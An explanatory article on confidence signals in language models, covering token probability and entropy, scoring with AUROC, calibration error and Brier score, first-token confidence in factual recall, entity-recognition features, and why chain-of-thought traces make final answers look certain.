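# Confidence Signals in Language Models: Single-Fact Recall and Multi-Step Reasoning

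## Confidence, uncertainty and how signals are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong answers are fluent and usually read much like its right ones. Confidence estimation is the attempt to tell them apart without looking up the truth. It uses confidence signals, which are numbers that a researcher can take from the model or its output and use to predict whether an answer is correct. Examples include the probability of the words in an answer and the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer.

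Most research on confidence signals tests models either on recalling one stored fact or on problems that require intermediate results, which the model often writes out. A signal can be much more informative on one kind of task than on the other, so it helps to know exactly what each signal measures.

### Token probability and token entropy

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, write the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, as a product with one factor per token:

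P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a token probability: the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, given everything before it.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens at one position. With the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary, the entropy at position i is

Hᵢ = − Σ P(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) × log P(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

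Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one token and 0.01 to each of three others. The entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it assigns 0.25 to each of the four, the entropy is 2 bits. The probability of the chosen token usually falls as entropy rises, but both can be low, because sampling occasionally picks a 1% token at a position where the entropy is low.

High-entropy positions are points where the text could have continued differently. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) calls the tokens that typically appear there "forking tokens". In one model the paper examined, these included "maybe" and "wait".

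### A fact and a word problem

Answering "What is the capital of Australia?" is single-hop recall because it requires one stored fact and no intermediate result. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.08 to "Sydney" (treating each name as one token), the competition between the right answer and a plausible wrong one is visible at the token that determines the answer.

A word problem might ask how many pencils a school has left after it buys 12 boxes of 8 and gives away 15. This is a multi-step task, and a model will typically write a chain of thought before it answers: 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 15 = 81. The full chain from one attempt is called a trace. Ma and colleagues divide a response into the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens, which here are "81".

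Suppose the model mistakenly writes 12 × 8 = 98. The subtraction then gives 83, and the model may write "83" as its final answer with a probability close to 1, because 83 follows from the line above. Any drop in token probability would have come earlier, at the multiplication. Ma and colleagues make the general point that answer tokens can be very likely given a wrong trace, while a low-probability token somewhere in the trace may mark the error.

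Like word problems, questions that link two facts have an intermediate result. For "What is the capital of the country that hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics?", that result is Brazil, though a model may answer without writing it down.

### Likelihood, uncertainty and correctness

Three quantities are easy to run together here, partly because all of them are, or can look like, probabilities.

The likelihood of a text, the product P(y | x) given above, depends heavily on the text's length. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a likelihood of only 0.13, but this doesn't mean its answer is probably wrong. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which in this case is 0.99. Likelihood also depends on wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, but the model divides the probability between them.

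A model's uncertainty about its next token may have nothing to do with the facts. A model can be split between opening with "The" and opening with "Canberra" when either sentence would give the right city. Conversely, a claim can be false even though each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

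A user wants to know the probability that the answer is correct, given the question and the response. Defining correctness requires a reference answer and a rule for comparing the model's answer with it, both of which come from outside the text. An exact match is enough for arithmetic. Free-form answers need a test of equivalent meaning or a second language model as judge, and the judge's mistakes may depend on the length of the response.

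Developers train language models to predict the next token. This objective does not force token probabilities to equal the chance of being right, though the two may be correlated. When the training text states a fact often and consistently, the high-probability answer tends to be true, but when the text repeats a popular error, the model gives that error a high probability. Researchers therefore need to measure how well any signal tracks correctness on each task.

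### Scoring a signal

A good confidence signal may rank correct answers above wrong ones, have values that match how often the answers are correct, or both. Xiong and colleagues treat these as separate problems, calling the first failure prediction and the second calibration.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.85 and 0.5. The 0.9 is higher than both wrong answers' scores, while the 0.8 and the 0.6 are each higher than only the 0.5. The correct answer therefore scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Squaring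 all five scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

Calibration error, in full expected calibration error or ECE, compares the values themselves with reality. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers nₘ in it:

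ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share correctₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

Under perfect calibration, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On small samples, the choice of bins affects the measured error a good deal. For the five answers above, a single bin gives an error of 0.13, while ten bins (0.8 up to but not including 0.9, and so on) give 0.33.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't use bins. The five answers have a Brier score of 0.24.

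These measures can disagree sharply. Here are three imaginary signals, each applied to a set of questions on which the model is right 70% of the time:

| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 for every correct answer, 0.97 for every wrong one | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 for 60% of answers (nine in ten of them right), 0.4 for the rest (four in ten right) | 0.79 | 0 | 0.15 |

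The constant 70% comes from Devic and colleagues, who use it to show that a signal can score well on calibration error while containing no information about individual answers. The 0.99/0.97 signal separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its Brier score is worse than the constant's because it assigns 97% confidence to every wrong answer. Token probabilities bunched just below 1 can show the same pattern.

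Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC for signals that are not naturally probabilities. If a model replies "very likely", calibration error and the Brier score depend on whether the researcher reads the phrase as 0.90 or 0.99, but AUROC does not change as long as the phrases stay in the same order. Trace length is another such signal, since it is not on a probability scale.

Another reason to look at ranking first is that bad calibration can often be repaired. With a set of answers already marked right or wrong, a researcher can fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic percentages. Ma and colleagues did this on mathematics questions with isotonic regression, a method that fits any curve that never decreases, and often needed as few as 50 marked examples. They also found that a curve fitted on one dataset or model often worked poorly on another. A strictly increasing conversion does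 not change AUROC, so it cannot fix a signal that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC has its own weaknesses. It measures how well a signal ranks answers, but acting only on answers with at least a 95% chance of being right requires calibrated values. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If the pool combines primary-school sums with olympiad problems, a signal that detects hard problems can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

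### What access each signal needs

| Signal | What it is | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | A figure for the answer tokens, or an average or other summary over the trace | Token probabilities |
| Trace length | The number of tokens written before the answer | The trace, or just a token count |
| Agreement | The share of repeated, independently sampled answers that coincide | Text only, from several runs |
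| Stated confidence | A percentage or phrase that the model gives about its own answer | Text only |
| Probe | The output of a small classifier trained to read correctness from the network | Internal activations, plus marked answers for training |

Some methods fit more than one row. In p(True), for example, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This resembles stated confidence but needs token probabilities. Measuring agreement between repeated answers takes only time and money, though on a multiple-choice test some answers will match by chance.

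Access to a model's internal information does not guarantee a much better confidence signal. Using 2023 models, Xiong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.605 for a method that used this information and 0.522 for one that used only text. Both scores are not far from 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

Commercial products also give less access to token probabilities than they once did. Providers that expose them return the logarithm of each token's probability, or "logprob". According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, does not support logprobs. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests to the rest of the family can include logprob settings only when reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and OpenAI lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as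 rejecting it too. A developer can therefore read the token probabilities of a fact that GPT-6 Luna recalls directly, but not those of an answer it reaches through hidden reasoning. With reasoning switched off, a prompt can still ask for the steps in the visible reply. Support was patchy in earlier models as well. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported server errors from GPT-5.2 when requesting two or more alternative tokens per position, which are needed to estimate entropy.

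The interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude ignores requests for log probabilities and always returns the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains that Google added the feature to its Vertex AI cloud service, which returns the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives. Entropy computed from this list is only approximate because the rest of the vocabulary is missing. A developer later reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. This is a single user's report about models older than Gemini 4.

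Raw traces are even harder to get. OpenAI does not expose the reasoning tokens of its commercial models, but it offers an optional summary. It also reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, so trace length is still available as a signal. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's current models omit even the summary by default, and when a developer requests one, a different model writes it. Counting hesitation words in such a summary would partly measure the summarizer's style. Google also offers optional summaries of its models' thinking.

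Agreement and stated confidence can still be measured under all of these restrictions, but researchers are less free to vary the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. They often vary it when they sample repeated answers, but OpenAI now tells developers to leave it out of reasoning requests, and Anthropic rejects values below 1 on its recent models.

Open models are the exception, because anyone can download them and read every probability and activation. OpenAI publishes some, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that these give access to the unedited reasoning trace. Research on token probabilities relies heavily on open models, most of them small. Ma and colleagues used Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-derived models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Devic and colleagues used Qwen-based models of 7 and 32 billion. Outsiders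 mostly cannot check whether their results hold for the strongest commercial systems.

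## Recalling a single fact: confidence at the first answer token

When a model answers a factual question in a few words, most of its measurable uncertainty is at the first token that carries content. For example, if the question is "Who painted *The Night Watch*?", the model's vocabulary might split two candidate names into "Rem" + "brandt" and "Verm" + "eer". The choice between the painters happens at the first token. Once the software has picked "Verm", almost nothing except "eer" can follow, so the second token gets a probability close to 1 even though the answer is wrong. That probability reflects the model's knowledge of how to spell Vermeer rather than of who painted the picture.

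### Commitment at the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured entropy at each token while Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA closed-book, meaning without documents to consult. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply after it. The drop alone proves little, since the first token of any answer narrows what can follow. However, first-token entropy also separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, first-token entropy had an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85 on three English question sets.

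A similar pattern appears in longer text. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used a corpus in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages in model responses. They tested how well entropy and related measures distinguish marked tokens from unmarked ones. The AUROC was close to 0.8 in all four models for the first token of a marked passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for the tokens after it. These models were working from supplied documents, so the result is only indirect evidence about recall. The first-token score also varied a lot between responses.

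Averaging token probabilities over a name can therefore obscure low confidence at the first token. If the first token has a probability of 0.4 and every later token 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.63 for a two-token name and 0.79 for a four-token name, even though the model's uncertainty about both names is the same.

To test whether the first token decides the answer, Sok and colleagues started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy in every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more answers than all longer correct openings combined.

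One objection is that the first token gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris if told it starts with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer and tried each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, which was wrong for it. They then compared cases in which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities.

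Either opening usually changed the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the answer changed on 74% of questions after the correct opening and on 78% after the wrong one. The wrong openings mostly led to wrong answers of the right type, such as another city. The continuation had lower average entropy after the correct opening in 60% to 67% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. The later tokens therefore contain a weak signal of correctness, but measuring it this way requires knowing the correct opening in advance.

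### Computing first-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turn the first position into a score. The model answers once by greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. A script skips any spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first content-bearing token. It takes the K most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes

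first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K, where H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is largest, at log K, when all K candidates are equally likely. The score is therefore 0 in that case and 1 when a single candidate has all the probability.

With four candidates, log₂ 4 is 2 bits. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the calculation is

H = 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.26 bits

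first-token confidence ≈ 1 − 1.26 / 2 = 0.37

If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits and the confidence is about 0.88.

Neither figure is the probability of a correct answer. In the first case, the leading candidate has a probability of 0.7, but the score is 0.37. If the remaining 0.3 had all gone to one other candidate, the score would have been 0.56, because entropy depends on how the rest of the probability is spread, not only on the leader's share. The score also depends on K. Gabriel and Wang use 100 candidates, which would give the distributions behind the two figures scores of 0.81 and 0.96. The choice of denominator doesn't affect AUROC, but anyone who wants to read the score as the probability of a correct answer has to calibrate it first.

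The score at the first token doesn't always reflect how confident the model is in its answer. "New York" and "New Delhi" may share their first token, so a model's uncertainty between them only appears at the second. When a model is split between "Mumbai" and "Bombay", the score is low although both names refer to the same city. The script also doesn't skip articles, so it scores "The Beatles" at "The". According to Sok and colleagues, the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, which narrows down the answer much less than a typical English first token. Supplying the Russian first token also helped less.

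### Results on PopQA and TriviaQA

Gabriel and Wang tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, with 1,000 questions for each combination of model and dataset. PopQA's questions are generated from a database with fixed templates, and many are about obscure people and works. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible and used a larger language model to judge whether each answer was correct.

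The main baseline was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the greedy answer. This method requires eleven answers per question and a second model to compare their meanings.

| Dataset | Model | Share correct | AUROC, first-token confidence | AUROC, semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 |
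| PopQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 |
| Mean of all six | | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 |

First-token confidence has a higher AUROC than semantic agreement in all six rows, but the differences are mostly small, and resampling the questions showed a statistically significant advantage in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe their score as matching semantic agreement, with about one eleventh of the computation for generation. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.700, although with Qwen on TriviaQA it was slightly higher than first-token confidence (0.774 against 0.772).

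One answer can be as informative as eleven because, for short answers, repeated sampling is largely an indirect way of measuring the distribution at the first token. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of that distribution, with many ties, while first-token confidence uses the probabilities themselves. The weakest sampling method, which only checked whether the first words matched, had a mean AUROC of 0.752. The correlation between first-token confidence and semantic agreement averaged 0.67, and combining the two raised AUROC by 0.021 on average. The samples added the most for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the gain was 0.045.

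Gabriel and Wang also checked whether their score only reflected answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation between confidence and length almost disappeared on PopQA. On TriviaQA it was still about −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, a small effect that they list as a limitation.

AUROC differed much more between datasets than between methods. Mean AUROC for first-token confidence was 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA. Semantic agreement fell almost as much, from 0.839 to 0.748, so the difference is probably mostly due to the questions. TriviaQA answers are longer and more varied in wording. PopQA's obscure names may also produce many errors that are easy to detect, because the model has little information and its probability spreads over many candidates.

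Part of the high score on PopQA could come from its mix of questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many published results on predicting errors have this problem. In one dataset, Llama 3 8B was right on nearly all questions in some domains and on almost none in others. A predictor trained on such data can score well by identifying the domain, without any information about whether the model knows the particular fact. Incomplete answer keys add to the problem. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors.

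First-token confidence requires no training, so it can't learn such shortcuts, but the mix of questions can still raise its AUROC, as with any signal. PopQA combines question types as different as capital cities and film producers, and Gabriel and Wang don't break their results down by type.

### Features for known and unknown entities

The formula doesn't explain why a model's probability is concentrated for one name and spread out for another. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, partly explains this difference.

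Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large set, to look for differences in the models' activations. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of entity, most clearly in the middle layers. One "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men", but not on the correct names.

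These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question, even when the subject was a well-known basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature made it invent details about an athlete who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

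The researchers also traced how the features influence recall. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract a fact about the entity from there and carry it to the position where the answer begins. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced the later heads' attention to the name, and increasing the known-entity feature raised it. If less information about the entity reaches the answer position, probability should be spread more evenly over the candidate answers there. This is an inference, since the experiments did not measure first-token entropy.

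Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a circuit that leads to refusal is active by default. A familiar name, such as that of basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress the circuit, and the model answers. Given the made-up name Michael Batkin, the model refuses. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

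The same thing can happen without intervention. According to Anthropic, the known-entity features sometimes activate for a name that the model recognizes but knows nothing else about. They then suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Recognizing a name is therefore a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the entity. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so other mechanisms may well be involved.

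Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that is more directly related to errors. It is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They measured it in a Gemma chat model between the question and the answer, excluding refusals, and it distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Some information about an error is therefore present before the model starts to answer.

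A refusal can get a high first-token confidence score even though it doesn't answer the question. For example, a model may be very likely to begin with "I", as in "I don't have that information." Anyone using the score has to filter out refusals first.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If activations contain information about upcoming errors, training might turn that information into a better confidence signal than the raw probabilities. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to produce such a signal and examined what the models had learned.

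The questions were multiple-choice and covered general science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without a chain of thought. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct option and called this its accuracy. They also computed output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy over the M answer options. Consistency has the same form as first-token confidence, with the answer options in place of the K most probable tokens. It is high whenever the model strongly favors one option, even a wrong one.

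Each model was then trained further, together with a small classifier that read its activations, to predict its accuracy before answering. The test questions covered topics absent from the training set. Before this training, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterward, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. The difference somewhat overstates the effect of training, because only the second figure comes from reading the models' activations.

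The average combines two quite different results. On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). A plot of predicted against actual accuracy was U-shaped because predictions were high both where the model reliably chose the right option and on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

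Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test set consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set contained other easy problems as well as harder multiplications. The medical test questions came from different specialties than the training questions. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the farther a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

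The trained predictor, then, largely reproduced a quantity that anyone can compute directly from the token probabilities when the questions were unfamiliar, but on familiar questions it had learned which kinds this model tends to get wrong, information the probabilities don't contain. These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, and they may differ for larger models or free-form answers.

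### False beliefs held with high probability

First-token confidence fails mainly on false beliefs, meaning wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability. Suppose a model assigns 0.97 to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and 0.01 to each of three other cities. Its first-token confidence is 0.88 on the four-candidate scale, the same as if it had assigned 0.97 to "Canberra", because the formula uses only the sizes of the probabilities and not which answers they belong to.

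A popular misconception in the training text can produce such a distribution, and so can a fact that changed after training, such as the name of a country's president. Gabriel and Wang state that their score can't be expected to catch these errors reliably. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions written to elicit common misconceptions.

Asking the model again doesn't help much. At a temperature of 0.7, which Gabriel and Wang used for their samples, the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.97 to more than 0.99, so ten samples would most likely all agree.

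AUROC gives a rough limit on how common such errors can be. If a fraction f of the wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as the right ones, a right answer scores higher than one of them only half the time on average, so the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − f/2. At most 25% of errors on PopQA can therefore be of this kind, given the mean AUROC of 0.875, and at most 47% on TriviaQA, where it is 0.764. The true shares may be much lower, because errors with only moderately high confidence also reduce the AUROC.

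Models give many wrong answers with less confidence. Sok and colleagues examined the smallest set of first tokens that together had 95% of the probability. For 43% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, this set included a token that begins a correct answer, so entropy may reflect the competition between answers. For the other 57%, the set included no such token, although in some of these cases the probability may have been spread across many weak candidates rather than concentrated on one wrong answer.

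Looking beyond the first token does not solve the problem. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 different characters, then used the model's own scores to choose among the resulting answers. At least one candidate was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but choosing by score improved accuracy only about as much as beam search, a standard method that explores several continuations at once. The model was usually more confident when continuing its own wrong opening than when continuing the correct one.

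Yax and colleagues suggest that this may be hard to overcome because training text contains false statements as well as true ones. A model may absorb both equally firmly and produce the same internal signal for each, so such errors may be undetectable from that signal. The arithmetic result from Yax and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since those models had learned from the marked answers to very similar questions. For an unfamiliar question, detecting a false belief may require outside evidence, such as a retrieved document.

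## Why the answer looks certain after a chain of thought

When a model recalls a fact directly, the probabilities at the first answer token show how uncertain it is between possible answers. With a chain of thought, that uncertainty appears in the trace instead. By the time the model writes its final answer, it has usually written the result a line or two above and only has to repeat it. The answer tokens are then as predictable as "eer" after "Verm", whether the answer is right or wrong.

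### One trace and all possible traces

Call the question q, the trace r and the answer a. The probability of the answer tokens is p(a | q, r), meaning how likely the model is to give this answer after this particular trace. On another run, the model might write a different trace and reach a different answer. The overall probability of an answer takes every possible trace into account and weights each by the probability that the model writes it:

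p(a | q) = Σ p(a | q, r) × p(r | q), summed over all traces r

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's confidence in its final answer as this sum. If the model answers without a trace, the sum has only one term and the two probabilities are the same.

Suppose a word problem has two plausible readings. With a probability of 0.6, the model writes a trace that leads to 42, and with a probability of 0.4, it writes one that leads to 36. After either trace, it gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 goes to some third answer. Then

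p(42 | q) = 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59

p(36 | q) = 0.4 × 0.99 ≈ 0.40

The answer tokens alone give a confidence score of 0.99 on nearly every run. If 42 is correct, the model is right on about 59% of runs, so the calibration error is about 0.40. Right and wrong answers have almost the same score, so the AUROC is near 0.5.

In the same example, the entropy of the final answer is about 1.04 bits before the model starts writing and 0.08 bits once the trace is complete. The 0.96-bit drop occurs at the tokens in the trace where the model settles on one reading of the problem.

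Nobody can compute the sum over traces exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible traces of just 100 tokens.

Even the exact sum would not be the probability that the answer is correct. An attempt that confirms its answer by a second method may deserve more confidence than an unchecked attempt with the same answer, but p(42 | q) is the same for both. The overall probability can also be badly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, and grouped differently worded answers by meaning. The models were well calibrated when they answered at once, even on mathematics. When they reasoned first, they became underconfident, meaning that their answers were right more often than the overall probabilities implied.

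### Answer tokens and whole responses in arithmetic

Ma and colleagues directly compared the two parts of a response, the reasoning trace and the final answer. They gave five open models word problems from three datasets: GSM8K (primary-school mathematics), SVAMP (simpler problems) and GSMHard (GSM8K problems with much larger numbers). One score was the average probability of the answer tokens, and another was the average over the whole response, including the trace.

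The whole-response average had the lower calibration error in all 15 pairings of model and dataset. With geometric instead of arithmetic means, it was lower in 14. The results for two of the datasets were as follows:

| Model | GSM8K: share correct | Calibration error, answer tokens | Calibration error, whole response | GSMHard: share correct | Calibration error, answer tokens | Calibration error, whole response |
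|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 35% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 0.218 | 0.124 | 26% | 0.725 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 32% | 0.637 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 96% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 81% | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 94% | 0.062 | 0.035 | 70% | 0.298 | 0.266 |

The DeepSeek accuracies are probably too low because the grading script searched for the answer after a particular marker, while DeepSeek was trained to put answers in a box.

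The answer-token calibration errors fit the derivation above. A signal that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has a calibration error equal to the share of wrong answers. Qwen3 8B was wrong on 4.2% of GSM8K and 19.0% of GSMHard, and its answer-token calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.190. Its answer-token confidence scores were so close to 1 that the calibration error only measures how often the model was wrong.

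The whole-response scores look better, but they have a similar problem. Their calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B rises from 0.053 on GSM8K to 0.457 on GSMHard. The sum of accuracy and calibration error is an upper limit on average confidence, and equals it if the signal is overconfident in every bin. For Llama 3.2 3B, this sum is 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.89 on GSMHard, although accuracy fell from 78% to 26%. For DeepSeek it is 0.90 and 0.91, and for Qwen3 4B it is 0.97 on both. Each model's average token probability therefore seems to have stayed nearly constant however hard the questions were, so calibration looks good where accuracy happens to be close to that constant.

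A signal with a nearly constant average could still separate right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. Ma and colleagues do not report AUROC, but they plot the average token probability of Llama 3.1 8B over the course of its GSM8K responses. The curves for right and wrong answers overlap at first and then move apart. But group averages can differ even when most individual responses overlap.

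Their Brier scores suggest that the separation is modest. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, here 82.4%, scores 0.145. The whole-response average scored 0.131, only a little better, and the answer tokens scored 0.167. After recalibration with isotonic regression, the answer tokens scored 0.134, so most of the whole response's apparent advantage came from the scale of the confidence values, at least for this model and dataset. Recalibration did not help every model this much. On GSM8K, the recalibrated answer tokens of Qwen3 4B scored 0.059, no better than a constant confidence.

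Li and colleagues made the missing AUROC comparison on nine open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using test sets balanced so that half the answers were correct. On GSM8K, averaging token probabilities over the answer gave an AUROC of 0.609, and averaging over the whole response gave 0.611. Averaging over the answer did better on MATH, a set of competition problems (0.742 against 0.690), and on BBH, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks (0.650 against 0.593). Calibration error was lower for whole responses on all three, as Ma and colleagues also found. A simple average over the whole response thus makes the scores less extreme without ranking answers any better, although other ways of combining the token probabilities may do better.

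Scores bunched near 1 also help explain why recalibration curves transfer poorly between datasets. If nearly every answer has the same score, the curve mainly reflects how often the model is right on the dataset used to fit it. When Ma and colleagues fitted a curve to the answer-token scores of Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, calibration error rose from 0.166 to 0.355.

They also tried to get more information from the answer tokens, while keeping the trace fixed, by using Monte Carlo dropout. This method processes the same response several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measures how much the predictions at the answer tokens differ. Confidence was about the same in each pass, but the predictions differed between passes. On GSMHard, the score based on these differences had a calibration error of 0.152 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.622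 for the answer tokens without dropout.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers used marked answers to choose a dropout rate for each model and dataset, which gave them a way to move the scores toward the model's accuracy. On GSMHard, four of the five models had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction would have. The researchers acknowledge that the method also does not measure uncertainty over other traces the model could have written.

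Asking the model afterward whether its answer is true, a method called p(True), has the same limitation, because the model reads its own trace before replying. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, p(True) reduced calibration error from 0.166 to 0.097. The error stayed at 0.062 for Qwen3 4B and rose slightly for DeepSeek, from 0.304 to 0.315.

### The same questions with and without a trace

If a chain of thought makes the answer tokens' probabilities uninformative, those probabilities should separate right from wrong answers better without it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su et al., 2025) tested this on three multiple-choice datasets. With a chain of thought, a DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge rose from 67% to 88%. The entropy over the answer options fell from 67.7 to 4.9 on the paper's scale,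 and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.78 to 0.70. AUROC also fell on the other two datasets, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell by 0.04 to 0.09.

The probabilities of wrong answers changed most. Before the chain of thought, the DeepSeek model usually gave wrong answers lower probabilities than its answers overall. Afterward, it gave high probabilities to both right and wrong answers.

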